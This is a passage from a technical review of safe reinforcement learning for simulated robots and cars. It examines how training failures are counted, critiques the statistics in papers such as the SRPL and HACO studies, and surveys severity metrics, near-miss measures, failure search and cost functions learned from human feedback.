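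HACO had about 30 violations in training and a success rate of 83% on unseen roads. SAC with reward shaping had about 2,768 violations, 92 times as many, and a success rate of 82%. The difference in violations is mostly because HACO trained for 30,000 steps and SAC for a million. Per 1,000 steps, HACO had 1.0 violations and SAC had 2.8.

The shorter training is an advantage because a car learning on hardware would crash far fewer times before it could drive. But SAC's count covers the whole million steps, including any after it had stopped improving. It would be fairer to compare the methods when each first reached, say, 80% success.

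After training, the HACO car was no safer than the SAC car, averaging 0.79 violations per test drive against 0.73 for SAC and 0.16 for a human driver. It also drove slowly and gave way often, probably because people tend to brake when they intervene.

One run took modest human effort. The person drove for 8,316 of the 30,000 steps, or about 14 minutes, but had to watch for the full 50 minutes. Less frequent takeovers seemed to make the result much worse, with the success rate falling to 40% in one test. Because of the labour involved, Li, Peng and Zhou ran the main experiment only three times and most variations once.

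Letting a person take over during training doesn't guarantee that the car learns to drive. HG-DAgger, an earlier method of this kind, had only 38 violations in training, but its car reached the destination in just 4% of test drives.

### Do failures in pretraining belong in the count?

Several of these low counts begin only after a long period of practice in which failures were acceptable.

| Experiment | Steps before the count begins | Steps in the count |
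|---|---|---|
| Srinivasan and colleagues, cube | 1,000,000 | 500,000 |
| Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues, cart | 2,000,000 | 500,000 |
| Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues, drone | 2,500,000 | 1,000,000 |

The cart's safety policy began with 5,000 steps of random actions. If the pole stayed up for 50 steps on average, those steps alone would include 100 mistakes, nearly four times the 27 in the worst run of the second phase.

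One argument for leaving these failures out is that if the first phase runs in a simulator and the second on a physical machine, only the second can break anything. Another is that HACO relies on a person who learned to drive long before the experiment, and people don't count a driving instructor's early mistakes against a pupil.

That argument works for a forecast of damage, but in the cube, cart and drone experiments both phases took place in a simulator. The second phase stands in for the real world, and for the cart and the drone it had the same physics as the first. A safety policy trained in a simulator and moved to a real drone would have to cope with differences between simulation and reality that this test leaves out. Even without those differences, the number of mistakes depended heavily on the quality of the safety policy. One of the cart's safety policies led to no mistakes in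 three runs, while the worst led to more than 25 in a run. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues traced the mistakes mainly to situations that the safety policy hadn't practised enough.

A comparison of how many failures different methods have while learning should include those from pretraining. In the cart experiment, the ordinary method started from scratch, so its total includes all its early failures, while the protected method's total leaves out those from its two million steps of pretraining. Srinivasan and colleagues made a fairer comparison by giving every method the same pretraining.

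However, counting all of pretraining against a single task can be too harsh, because one safety policy can reduce failures in many later tasks. Suppose that pretraining causes 5,000 failures, after which each new task leads to 10 failures instead of 1,000. The cumulative total is higher than with learning from scratch for the first five tasks and lower from the sixth onwards. Readers could make this calculation if researchers reported the failures in each phase separately, along with where each phase took place.

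## Does warning the learner of nearby failures make training safer?

Mani and colleagues counted CPO's 6,667 dropped pens to test their own method, SRPL (Safety Representations for Policy Learning). SRPL gives the policy an additional input, a forecast of how soon a failure is likely from the current state. It blocks no actions and adds no penalty, so researchers can combine it with CPO or almost any other training method. The forecasting network starts untrained and learns from the same attempts as the policy, so the count includes every failure it learns from.

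### Why early failures can make a learner timid

A new policy fails often, so its early experience is mostly of failure. Earlier research found that deep reinforcement learning can give too much weight to early experience, an effect called *primacy bias*. Mani and colleagues argue that penalties for failure make this bias worse. The learner comes to rate almost every situation as dangerous, so it explores less and never collects the experience that would correct its estimates.

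In the island grid world, a learner that kept away from the water seldom reached its goal. The experiment used four maps with different starting points, goals and water. The learner saw a picture of the whole grid and gave low values to every square, whether or not there was water next to it. A second learner also received the distance to the nearest water. It gave low values to squares next to the water and high values to squares three steps away, explored more of the island, and found the best route.

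The picture already showed where the water was, so the extra number added no information and only made an important fact easier to use. This fits the diagnosis but doesn't prove it, since a useful number might help any learner, timid or not.

Another possible remedy is to reset the network now and then so that it forgets its early failures. When Mani and colleagues tried this on the island, the learner failed much more often and did little better at the task.

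### How the forecast works

SRPL trains a second network, the *steps-to-cost model*, to estimate how far a robot hand is from danger, because the exact distance isn't available. After each episode, the program labels every state with the number of steps until the next failure. The largest possible label is the *safety horizon*, which is also given to states with no failure ahead.

Suppose the horizon is 8 steps and the hand drops the pen at step 9. To simplify the prediction, the program also groups the labels into bins, here of two steps each:

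| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps until the drop | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Label (maximum 8) | 8 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Bin | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The bins here follow the procedure in Keswani and Bhattacharyya's later driving study, in which the last bin also contains any label above its range. If the hand had held the pen throughout, all ten states would have had the label 8 and gone into bin 3. If a drive continues after a crash, the later states get their labels from the next crash.

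For the pen and driving tasks, Mani and colleagues used a horizon of 40 steps and bins of 4, which makes ten bins. The network takes a state and outputs a probability for each bin. Its training minimises the average of

$$-\log S_\nu(y\mid s),$$

where $s$ is a state, $y$ is its correct bin, and $S_\nu(y\mid s)$ is the probability that the network with weights $\nu$ gives to that bin. If the network gives the correct bin a probability of 0.2, the loss is 1.61. At 0.8 it is only 0.22.

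The policy then receives both the state and the forecast:

$$s'=\big(s,\;S_\nu(s)\big).$$

In the pen task, this means 55 numbers instead of 45. As on the island, the policy could in principle work out everything in the forecast from the state. The likely advantage is faster learning, because one dropped pen provides labels for up to 40 earlier states, while the cost signal marks only the drop.

A full set of probabilities is more useful than an average. If a grip leads to a drop within 5 steps half the time and to no drop the other half, the average label is about 22, which matches neither outcome.

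The forecasting network learns from recent episodes, including some from slightly older policies, and discards the oldest ones. Mani and colleagues also tried giving CPO a single estimate of the current policy's chance of failure, which didn't help, probably because CPO already estimates expected cost. A full forecast trained only on the current policy's episodes helped, but less than one trained on episodes from a mixture of recent policies.

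The labels have two weaknesses. First, as Mani and colleagues acknowledge, the model can miss distant dangers. A state at the start of a long one-way track to a hazard looks safe because the hazard is many steps away. Second, when an episode runs out of time, states near the end can get the safest label without being followed for the full horizon. If an episode stops at step 200 without a drop, the state at step 195 gets the safest label, although the simulator ran for only five more steps. With a horizon of 40, this affects about a fifth of the states in such an episode.

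### Fewer drops and more arrivals

Mani and colleagues added SRPL to four training methods and ran each version with five seeds. TRPO-PID is a Lagrangian method with the PID adjustment.

| Method | Pens dropped | Driving success rate | Driving total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 6,667 ± 363 | 0.088 ± 0.10 | 2,715 ± 366 |
| CPO with SRPL | 4,797 ± 931 | 0.47 ± 0.34 | 1,997 ± 151 |
| TRPO-PID | 6,629 ± 445 | 0.076 ± 0.17 | 2,471 ± 1,326 |
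| TRPO-PID with SRPL | 5,311 ± 741 | 0.12 ± 0.29 | 2,001 ± 1,014 |
| CRPO | 5,752 ± 1,146 | 0.22 ± 0.24 | 2,966 ± 732 |
| CRPO with SRPL | 4,626 ± 447 | 0.53 ± 0.18 | 2,889 ± 549 |
| Sauté RL | 9,100 ± 2,557 | 0.08 ± 0.09 | 10,170 ± 1,196 |
| Sauté RL with SRPL | 6,316 ± 1,634 | 0.15 ± 0.12 | 8,682 ± 814 |

Every average improved with SRPL. Encouragingly, the learners became safer without doing less. CPO dropped 28% fewer pens, and its return in the pen task rose from 4,154 to 7,176. In driving, its total cost fell by 26% while its success rate rose from about 9% to 47%.

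In the driving task, SRPL more than doubled CRPO's success rate but lowered its total cost by only 3%, much less than the spread between runs, so CRPO crashed about as much as before. Some of the improvement in the pen task may come from longer episodes, which lower the failure count by themselves.

The spread across runs makes some of these results uncertain, and Mani and colleagues don't define the ± figures. If they are standard deviations across the five runs, the fall in CPO's dropped pens is about 4.2 times its standard error, and the rise in its driving success is 2.4 times. If they are standard errors, the ratios are only 1.9 and 1.1. Either way, the fall in dropped pens is the stronger result. All four methods improved, which adds some support, though any quirk of the two tasks would affect all four.

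CPO and the other methods also drove poorly to begin with. Their usual settings didn't train well on the driving task, so Mani and colleagues made the policy updates smaller to stabilise training. Even the best success rate with SRPL, 53%, is well below the 80% that Li and colleagues reported for SAC with reward shaping, although the roads and traffic may have differed. These results show only that SRPL can help a learner that performs poorly.

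In the navigation tasks, SRPL mainly improved performance. On one of them, CPO's return rose from 6.25 to 11.63, while its cost rate fell from 0.0161 to 0.0149. Mani and colleagues report this 7.5% fall as 19.67%. Their figure matches the fall in the part of the cost rate above 0.01, which is equivalent to the limit of 10 per episode if episodes last 1,000 steps. Both percentages are correct, but a reader could easily mistake the larger one for the fall in the whole cost rate.

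A forecasting model can also carry over to a new task. Mani and colleagues trained the steps-to-cost model while a simulated robot learned to press buttons, then used it without further training while a new policy learned to reach a goal. This policy learned faster than CPO alone and met the cost limit sooner. In the end it performed worse than a policy whose forecasts came from a model trained on the goal task, but continuing to train the transferred model closed this gap.

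### Strict limits and small budgets

The pen experiments allowed one drop in ten attempts because stricter limits stopped the hand from learning. As the limit fell, the hand trained with CPO dropped fewer pens and behaved more cautiously, until it kept still at a limit of 0.01.

Mani and colleagues see this as more evidence that early penalties make learners timid. CPO's procedure could also explain it, even if early failures had no lasting influence. When a policy is far over the limit, CPO only makes updates that reduce failures, and keeping still may be the easiest way to stop dropping the pen. An experiment could separate the explanations by starting with a policy that can already turn the pen and then applying the limit of 0.01. If early failures cause the timidity, the hand should keep turning the pen.

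Researchers could also vary the limit during training. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes Simmer, a method that changes the safety budget on a schedule and improved safe exploration in experiments.

Mani and colleagues compared CPO with and without SRPL at several cost limits, on the pen task and on a four-legged walking robot. The SRPL version achieved better trade-offs between return and total cost, and its advantage grew as the limit got stricter. But neither version could learn the pen task with a limit of 0.

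Sauté RL had the opposite problem in driving. Its total cost of 10,170 was more than three times that of any other method. As in the pen task, a single step of contact uses up the whole budget, so the remaining budget in the policy's input gives no warning beforehand. An SRPL forecast, by contrast, can change while the car is still approaching the obstacle.

Sauté RL's fixed penalty may also have contributed, because once the car is over budget, the learner has no incentive to avoid another crash. This would explain why SRPL cut Sauté RL's driving cost by only 15%, since a better forecast doesn't change the penalty.

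*SHAPO* (Mani, Pequignot and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with the same lead author, presents a method that makes learners more cautious. The method is based on the idea that a policy is least reliable where it has little experience. Before each update, it finds a nearby version of the policy that should perform worse and uses that version to calculate the direction of the update. This increases the effect on the policy of rare actions that turn out badly and reduces the effect of rare actions that turn out well.

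In the SHAPO paper's simplified mathematical model, suppose the policy takes an unusual action, three standard deviations from its typical choice. An ordinary update has a strength of 30 whether the action turns out 10 points better or 10 points worse than average. SHAPO's adjustment raises the strength to about 39 for the worse outcome and lowers it to about 23 for the better one.

This adjustment improved safety, performance or both when the researchers added it to existing methods on two navigation tasks and two walking tasks, with five seeds each. It should have made results worse if early failures simply made learners timid, so giving failures more weight doesn't always lead to a timid policy. Timidity may arise mainly when a learner can't tell which states are dangerous and becomes cautious everywhere, as on the island. SHAPO's tests didn't include a robot hand or a car, so they don't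 show which explanation is right for those tasks.

### A test on recorded city traffic

In December 2025, Keswani and Bhattacharyya tested SRPL on more realistic roads. They used MetaDrive to recreate recorded scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and nuPlan's Boston recordings, with other vehicles that react to the learner's car. The Waymo scenes averaged 85 vehicles and a route of 130 metres, and the nuPlan scenes averaged 52 vehicles and a route of 90 metres.

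They trained five methods with and without SRPL for 3.84 million steps, using four seeds and 5,000 scenes from one collection. They tested the policies on 1,000 other scenes from the same collection. The horizon was 60 steps and each bin covered 2 steps, a finer forecast than in the original study. Each arrow in the table points from the result without SRPL to the result with it.

| Method | Waymo success | Waymo cost | nuPlan success | nuPlan cost |
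|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 0.88 → 0.82 | 2.00 → 1.52 | 0.79 → 0.78 | 3.26 → 1.33 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.81 → 0.90 | 2.03 → 1.54 | 0.72 → 0.66 | 1.57 → 1.15 |
| TRPO-PID | 0.67 → 0.92 | 1.15 → 1.22 | 0.52 → 0.71 | 2.49 → 5.17 |
| CRPO | 0.82 → 0.83 | 2.61 → 1.60 | 0.92 → 0.74 | 1.56 → 3.52 |
| P3O | 0.89 → 0.93 | 1.96 → 1.25 | 0.78 → 0.85 | 3.24 → 2.75 |

The results are much more mixed than in the original study. Across the ten comparisons, success rose in six and average cost fell in seven, but both improved in only four. P3O was the only method that improved on both measures in both collections. On nuPlan, CRPO got worse on both measures, and TRPO-PID reached its destination more often but its cost doubled.

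In the original driving task, SRPL raised CPO's success rate more than that of any other method. Here, CPO's success rate fell with SRPL from 88% to 82% on the Waymo scenes and barely changed on nuPlan, while its cost fell on both. Keswani and Bhattacharyya suggest that CPO's small updates combined with the forecasts make it too conservative in complex traffic. If so, SRPL contributed to the excessive caution it is meant to prevent. But this explanation doesn't fully fit the data, because CPO left the road in 21% of the Waymo scenes with SRPL, compared with 16% without it.

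These costs come from tests of finished policies, whereas the original study summed cost over all of training. A lower cost here means that SRPL produced a safer driver, not that the driver crashed less while learning.

### Statistics that are hard to reconcile

In 19 of the 20 average costs in the table, the standard deviation across scenes is larger than the average. For CPO on the Waymo scenes, the average is 2.00 and the standard deviation is 6.38. This happens when most drives have a cost of 0 and a few have a high cost. If nine drives in ten had a cost of 0 and the tenth had a cost of 20, the average would be 2 and the standard deviation 6.

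The averages are still of some use, because a standard deviation of 6.38 over 1,000 scenes gives a standard error of only about 0.2. But this measures how much the result might change with different scenes, not with different training runs. To judge whether SRPL will help the next time someone trains a car, a reader needs to know how much results vary between training runs, and the sample for that is only four seeds.

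In the table, the method with the lowest success rate in each collection gained the most from SRPL, and on nuPlan the method with the highest success rate lost the most. SRPL may help weak learners more, but chance differences between training runs could also explain part of this pattern. A method can look weak because its few training runs went badly, and a fresh set of runs would then probably do better with or without SRPL.

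The reported effect sizes are a separate problem. Keswani and Bhattacharyya compared each pair of cars with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences between paired results. They calculated the effect size as

$$r=\frac{|z|}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $z$ is the test's standardised result and $n$ is the sample size. They call any $r$ of 0.5 or more large. For PPO-Lagrangian's rise in success from 81% to 90% on the Waymo scenes, they report an $r$ of 0.85.

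This can't be right if $n$ is 1,000. Let $b$ be the number of scenes in which only the car with SRPL succeeds, and $c$ the number in which only the other car does. All the differences then have the same size, and the test reduces to

$$z=\frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}.$$

A nine-point rise means $b-c$ is 90. The largest possible $z$ is $\sqrt{90}$, or about 9.5, which would require 90 improvements and no reversals. Dividing by $\sqrt{1000}$ gives an $r$ of 0.30, so the true $r$ can't be much higher, even allowing for rounding in the success rates.

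The same formula gives 0.85 only if $n$ is about 106. That would be the number of scenes in which the two cars had different outcomes, 98 in SRPL's favour and 8 against. On this reading, the effect size measures how one-sided those differences were and excludes the other 894 scenes, in which SRPL made no difference to success.

A calculation error could also produce the figure. If a program left out the unchanged scenes when adding up the ranks but used 1,000 as the sample size when calculating $z$, almost any pair of cars with few differing outcomes would get an $r$ just below 0.87. Two equally good cars that each won 50 scenes would get 0.86. The reported effect sizes for success are 0.85, 0.86 and 0.85 for improvements of 9, 25 and 7 percentage points. Such similar values for such different improvements fit this explanation, though they don't prove it.

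The significance results don't fit 1,000 pairs either. Keswani and Bhattacharyya don't mark P3O's rise from 89% to 93% on the Waymo scenes as significant. With about 110 failures for one car and 70 for the other, the outcomes can differ in at most 180 scenes, so $z$ must be at least $40/\sqrt{180}$, or about 3, well above the usual threshold of 1.96. Until someone resolves these discrepancies, the success rates and costs are a better guide than the effect sizes.

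### Noisy sensors and unfamiliar traffic

SRPL had a clearer advantage in Keswani and Bhattacharyya's noise test. They added random errors to the distance readings and tested the Waymo-trained cars on 500 scenes at each noise level. CPO's average cost rose from about 2 to more than 10 even with fairly little noise, while CPO with SRPL stayed below 3 at every level tested.

They also compared the cars' steering and acceleration commands for 100 observations with and without added noise. CPO's commands varied much more than the SRPL version's, especially at the higher of two noise levels. This is somewhat surprising, because the forecast comes from the same noisy readings as the rest of the policy's input, but it may change less than the individual readings do. Resistance to independent random errors may not carry over to rain, fog and lens flare, which can cause errors in many readings at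 once.

SRPL's advantage was less consistent when the cars drove, without further training, in scenes from the collection they hadn't trained on. Of the ten comparisons, success improved in five and cost in six. When CPO moved from Waymo to nuPlan scenes, its success was 83% with SRPL and 79% without, and its cost was 0.86 with SRPL and 2.13 without. On the same move, P3O's success was only 56% with SRPL, compared with 75% without, although P3O had benefited most reliably from SRPL on familiar traffic.

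Keswani and Bhattacharyya recommend PPO-Lagrangian with SRPL when safety matters most, because SRPL lowered its cost in all four combinations of training and test scenes. But success fell in three of the four. For the car trained on nuPlan scenes and tested on Waymo scenes, SRPL cut cost by 58%, from 3.49 to 1.45, but it also cut the average share of the route completed by about half, from 73% to 37%. Most of the apparent gain in safety therefore came from driving less.

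## What do failure counts leave out?

A failure count records how often the learner did something the designers had listed as unsafe, but not how bad each failure was or how narrowly the learner avoided others. It also gives little information about situations too rare to come up in a few test drives, and none about harms the designers forgot to list.

### One long scrape or thirty brief touches

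Suppose two simulated cars each drive for 200 steps. One scrapes along a barrier for 30 steps in a row, and the other touches the barrier 30 separate times, for one step each. Both have a failure count of 30. In *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) argue that the long scrape is worse because a prolonged violation does more harm than a few brief ones and gives the learner less information about where the safe region ends.

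They propose a measure called *expected maximum consecutive cost steps* (EMCC). For each episode, they divide the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps by the length of the episode. They keep the highest result in each batch of episodes and average over the batches:

$$\text{EMCC}=\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\max_{\tau\in D}\frac{m_\tau}{l_\tau}\Big].$$

Here $D$ is a batch, $m_\tau$ is the longest unsafe run in episode $\tau$, and $l_\tau$ is the episode's length. If each batch contains one drive, the drive with the long scrape scores 30/200 = 0.15 and the drive with the brief touches scores 1/200 = 0.005.

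Eckel and colleagues calculated EMCC for five training methods on seven simulated tasks, with three seeds. They split training into thirds and averaged only the highest tenth of the batch scores. In the task below, the goal is to move a point as close as possible to the centre of a forbidden region, and the cost limit is 5. WCSAC is a version of SAC that limits the average cost of the worst half of episodes, and SAC-LB is a version that replaces an adjustable penalty with a smooth barrier function.

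| Method | Cost rate in training | EMCC, first third | EMCC, middle third | EMCC, last third | Cost of final policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 0.11 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 8.28 |
| WCSAC | 0.11 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| SAC-LB | 0.11 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 0.19 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.47 | 6.29 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 9.00 |

CPO, WCSAC and SAC-LB had the same cost rate, but CPO's longest violations became much shorter as training went on. Near the end of training, the other two methods' worst episodes still included one unbroken violation that lasted about half the episode.

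A low EMCC isn't always a good sign. TRPO-Lagrangian had the lowest values in the later stages because it had settled into a path straight through the forbidden region. Its final policy took 9 unsafe steps in a 50-step episode, or 0.18 of the episode, which almost exactly matches its EMCC. Eckel and colleagues therefore recommend reading EMCC together with the episodic cost, which stayed above the limit for TRPO-Lagrangian.

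Batch size also affects the comparison. CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian collected ten episodes per batch in this task, while the three SAC methods collected one. Suppose one episode in a hundred has a violation lasting half its length and the rest have none. The highest tenth of the scores then averages 0.5 with batches of ten and 0.05 with batches of one. CPO's low values are therefore more impressive, but a high value for CPO or TRPO-Lagrangian in another task could partly result from its larger batches.

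EMCC doesn't include force or speed either. A head-on collision that lasts one step scores the same as brushing a traffic cone for one step. A single safe step in the middle of a long scrape cuts the score in half.

### Severity and near misses

For robots that handle objects, the worst violations can be the shortest. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for robot policies that act on camera images and written instructions, reports that excessive force typically lasts one to four control steps, or 50 to 200 milliseconds. An object pushed more than 5 millimetres out of place usually stays there, so that violation typically lasts 42 to 47 steps. Measuring harm by duration would therefore rank nudging a bottle as far worse than crushing an egg.

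A graded cost handles this better. For a simulated cart balancing a pole, *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (2026) defines *risk severity* as

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\max(0,\ |\theta_t|-7^\circ),$$

where $\theta_t$ is the angle of the pole at step $t$ and $T$ is the number of steps. But because this is an average, a long, slight lean can score the same as a brief, severe one. Reporting the worst step as well avoids this, as with the two limits that Zhou and colleagues set for robot hands.

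Some measures of "magnitude" don't capture severity. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* averages how far the episodic cost exceeds the limit in episodes that break it. If the cost only records whether each step is unsafe, this measure is the average number of unsafe steps beyond the limit in those episodes.

A drive without contact can also be dangerous. Suppose a car approaches a stationary truck at 20 metres per second and swerves when it is 10 metres away. Its failure count is 0, though it was half a second from a crash. The usual measure of this danger is *time to collision*, the gap between two vehicles divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. But this measure misses tailgating. A car half a metre behind another at the same speed isn't closing the gap, so its time to collision is infinite. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization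 for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) reports both time to collision and the distance between bumpers, which together describe risky traffic more completely.

*ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026), another robot benchmark, counts the steps during which any safety margin is too small:

$$\text{risk exposure time}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{I}\big(q_k(s_t)<\epsilon_k\ \text{for some } k\big).$$

Here $q_k(s_t)$ is the margin for hazard $k$, such as the distance to a hot object, and $\epsilon_k$ is the smallest acceptable margin. Counting near misses distinguishes a policy that keeps its distance from one that avoided failure by luck. Near misses also happen more often than failures, so the same number of test episodes produces more data. The disadvantage is that somebody has to choose the margins.

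A policy can have few failures because it had few opportunities to fail. *SafeManip* (2026) adjusts for this by dividing violations by the number of times the robot did something a rule applies to. Suppose one robot moves ten glasses and breaks one, while another stalls before it reaches any. The first has a breakage rate of 10%. The second has no breakage rate, although it would rank first on a plain count. *SafeManip* also reports how much of the task each policy attempted, because a clean score from one or two attempts is weak evidence.

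### What ten clean drives can prove

A finished policy may still fail too rarely for an ordinary test to reveal it. Suppose it fails in a share $p$ of episodes, and that the episodes are independent. The chance that $n$ episodes in a row are clean is

$$(1-p)^n .$$

If this chance is below 5%, a clean test is good evidence that the failure rate is lower than $p$. Setting it equal to 0.05 and solving for $p$ gives the highest failure rate that the test can't rule out at 95% confidence:

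$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}\quad\text{for large } n .$$

| Clean episodes | Highest failure rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Huang and colleagues trained a simulated car in MetaDrive with their method, SafeDreamer, for 4 million steps. It reached its destination in all ten test drives, which they report as a 100% success rate. By the formula, ten successes in ten drives support only the claim that the true rate is at least about 74%. That estimate applies only to the one road they used for both training and testing, although the other cars started each drive in new positions.

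The 100% also measures only whether the car arrived. The car's average cost was 2.2 per drive, so some steps in its ten successful drives were unsafe.

Confirming that a failure rate is very low takes an impractical number of tests. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a company that considers one accident caused by its car worse than the benefits of 100 million faultless miles. To show with 95% confidence that the car causes fewer than one accident per 100 million miles, the company would need about 300 million miles without one.

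Simulators make testing cheaper, but it can still take a long time. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) gives the example of a four-legged robot that fails in about 3.6 of every 10,000 episodes. Observing one failure takes about 2,800 episodes on average, and a precise estimate based on 100 failures takes about 280,000. At that rate, a test of 50 episodes would have no failures 98% of the time.

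### Searching for failures instead of waiting for them

A faster approach is to test the policy where it is most likely to fail. Uesato and colleagues did this with a network that predicts how likely the policy is to fail from a given starting situation. The finished policy fails too rarely to provide enough examples, so they trained the network on failures by earlier, weaker versions of the policy. For each test, their program draws many starting situations at random and runs the policy only in the one with the highest predicted risk.

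Researchers tested a method of searching for failures on five simulated cars, counting any collision with a wall as a failure, and on five simulated humanoids that had to stay standing. For the cars, random testing took a median of 1,000 episodes to find one failure, and the search took 5. The median reduction was a factor of 198. For the humanoids, random testing took a median of 110,000 episodes and the search took 33, with a median reduction of a factor of about 3,100. The humanoids had trained for about 300,000 episodes, so a reliable random test could take longer than the training.

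The share of failures in such a search isn't the policy's failure rate, because the program deliberately picks hard situations. *Importance sampling* corrects for this by giving each failure a weight. Suppose that 1% of roads are hard, but half of the tests use hard roads. Hard roads are then 50 times as common in the tests as they should be, so each failure on one counts as 1/50. If the car fails in 10 of 50 tests on hard roads and in none of 50 on easy ones, the estimate is

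$$\frac{10\times 0.02}{100}=0.002,$$

or one failure in 500 drives. With this kind of correction, Uesato and colleagues needed 750 driving tests to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three, with 95% reliability. Random testing needed 11,000.

Their search also helped them choose between policies. When they compared 50 versions of a humanoid policy, 36 never failed in random tests that lasted longer than training, so they could not rank those 36 by the results. The search quickly exposed the weak ones and led to a policy that was more than three times as reliable. However, if the predictor underestimates the risk of some situations, the search will rarely test them and often underestimate the failure rate.

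Researchers have since applied failure search to more realistic systems. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) used two search methods on a commercial self-driving truck system and found rare failures where random simulation had found none. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) searched for small changes in an object's shape that make a robot fail to grasp, insert or open it, and found severe failures that standard tests miss. The adversarial driving study that measured time to collision also found failures that didn't involve a crash, such as a car stalling at an intersection.

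A search for failures can create situations that would never happen, and a failure in one of those isn't a reason to distrust the car. *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) warns that many search methods work poorly when several road users interact, and that methods based on simplified traffic models can make the simulation less realistic.

### Do training failures predict later ones?

Uesato and colleagues' search depends on the assumption that a policy's early and final versions fail in related situations. Biagiola and Tonella (2023), in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, examined this assumption using policies that park a car, drive a car along a track, and make a humanoid walk. They trained each policy until it had succeeded in 100 episodes in a row, then used its training failures to look for situations where it would still fail.

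The researchers left out the earliest failures because a new learner acts at random and fails almost anywhere. This premise is sensible, but they didn't test it directly. When they tuned their failure predictors, they tried discarding the first 5% to 80% of episodes, but never tried keeping them all. The best predictors left out the first 50% for parking, 10% for the humanoid and 30% for the track.

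The later failures were useful for finding situations where the finished policies still failed. Each finished policy failed in about one of 100 random situations. The version of the search that found the most failures started from past training failures and made those situations harder. It found an average of 27 failures per 100 situations for parking, 4 for the humanoid and 42 for the track.

However, this depends on the policy. Biagiola and Tonella also trained more robust policies in simpler environments. Replaying those policies' training failures exposed an average of only one or two failures per task, hardly more than random testing. Using a predictor trained on how close each episode came to failure exposed 3, 12 and 10 failures in the three tasks. For a policy that seldom fails, near misses may therefore be more informative than failures.

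These results show where a policy fails, but not whether methods with fewer failures in training produce safer final policies. Eckel and colleagues provide some evidence on this, reporting both the cost rate in training and the cost of the final policy for five methods on seven tasks. The two scores rank the methods in the same order on one task. On three others, the rankings differ only by a swap of two neighbouring methods.

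In the remaining three tasks, the scores agree much less. On the task in the table above, policies with the same training cost rate of 0.11 had final costs of 8.28, 0.01 and 0. On a navigation task with a cost limit of 25, CPO had the lowest training cost rate, at 0.01, but its final policy had a cost of 42.6. TRPO-Lagrangian's training cost rate was five times as high, but its final cost was lower, at 27.07.

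Fewer training failures tend to go with a safer final policy, but the exceptions are too large for the count to replace testing the final policy. Some of this correlation is automatic, because the count includes failures by the last policies in training, which are nearly the same as the final one. A fairer experiment would count only failures in the first half of training and check whether they predict how safe the final policy is.

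An algorithm's final results also don't reliably predict how it behaved during training. *CRAX* notes that two algorithms with the same final reward and cost can differ substantially during training, so it also reports how far each algorithm exceeded the cost limit on average over all of training.

### Harms missing from the rule

Every measure so far depends on someone's definition of what is unsafe. MetaDrive doesn't count a failure when a car cuts in so sharply that another has to brake hard, as long as the two don't touch. A hand could satisfy the forefinger rules by putting the strain on its other fingers. Some benchmarks add rules for side effects, and *ForesightSafety-VLA* checks for spills, displaced objects and contact with things the robot should leave alone. These rules help, but they too cover only what someone has listed.

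A learner may also lower its cost without becoming safer. Under MetaDrive's published cost rule, leaving the road ends the episode without adding to the cost, unless the car touches a sidewalk or building. A car scraping along a barrier could therefore keep its cost down by driving off the road. Eckel and colleagues warn of a similar loophole in a task where a simulated robot can end the episode early by falling.

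One remedy is to learn the cost from people's judgements. In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) divide each episode into segments and ask an evaluator to mark a segment unsafe if anything unsafe happens in it. Every state in the segment gets the same label. The learned cost of a state is 1 if it appears more often in unsafe segments than in safe ones, and 0 otherwise.

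This makes the learned cost too high in some safe situations. Suppose an empty stretch of road appears in 30 segments that end in a crash and in 20 that don't. The road is harmless, but the method gives it a cost of 1. With enough feedback, the learned cost is never too low, so a policy that meets the limit on the learned cost also meets the true limit. However, the policy earns a lower return because it avoids some safe situations.

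On 7 of 11 standard tasks, the method reached about 80% of the performance of the best run that used the true cost. It also worked on three simulated highway tasks, but there it needed a label for every time step, because a new policy drove so badly that an evaluator would have marked every longer segment as unsafe.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) uses comparisons between pairs of episodes as well as safe or unsafe labels. The standard way to learn from comparisons ranks episodes well but estimates the size of their costs poorly. In a simplified example, nine drives out of ten have a cost of 0 and the tenth has a cost of 30 because one collision led to several more, so the average is 3. A model that gave the tenth drive a cost of 10 would still rank all the drives correctly, but its average would be 1. If the limit on the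 average were 2, the policy would wrongly appear safe.

Their remedy is to push the estimated cost of every unsafe episode past the limit by a set margin. These are their results on a navigation task:

| Cost used in training | Return | True cost (limit 20) |
|---|---|---|
| The true cost | 23.50 | 20.70 |
| Learned from comparisons, with the margin | 23.41 | 18.50 |
| Learned from comparisons, without the margin | 24.26 | 26.97 |
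| Chirra and colleagues' method | 5.78 | 8.20 |

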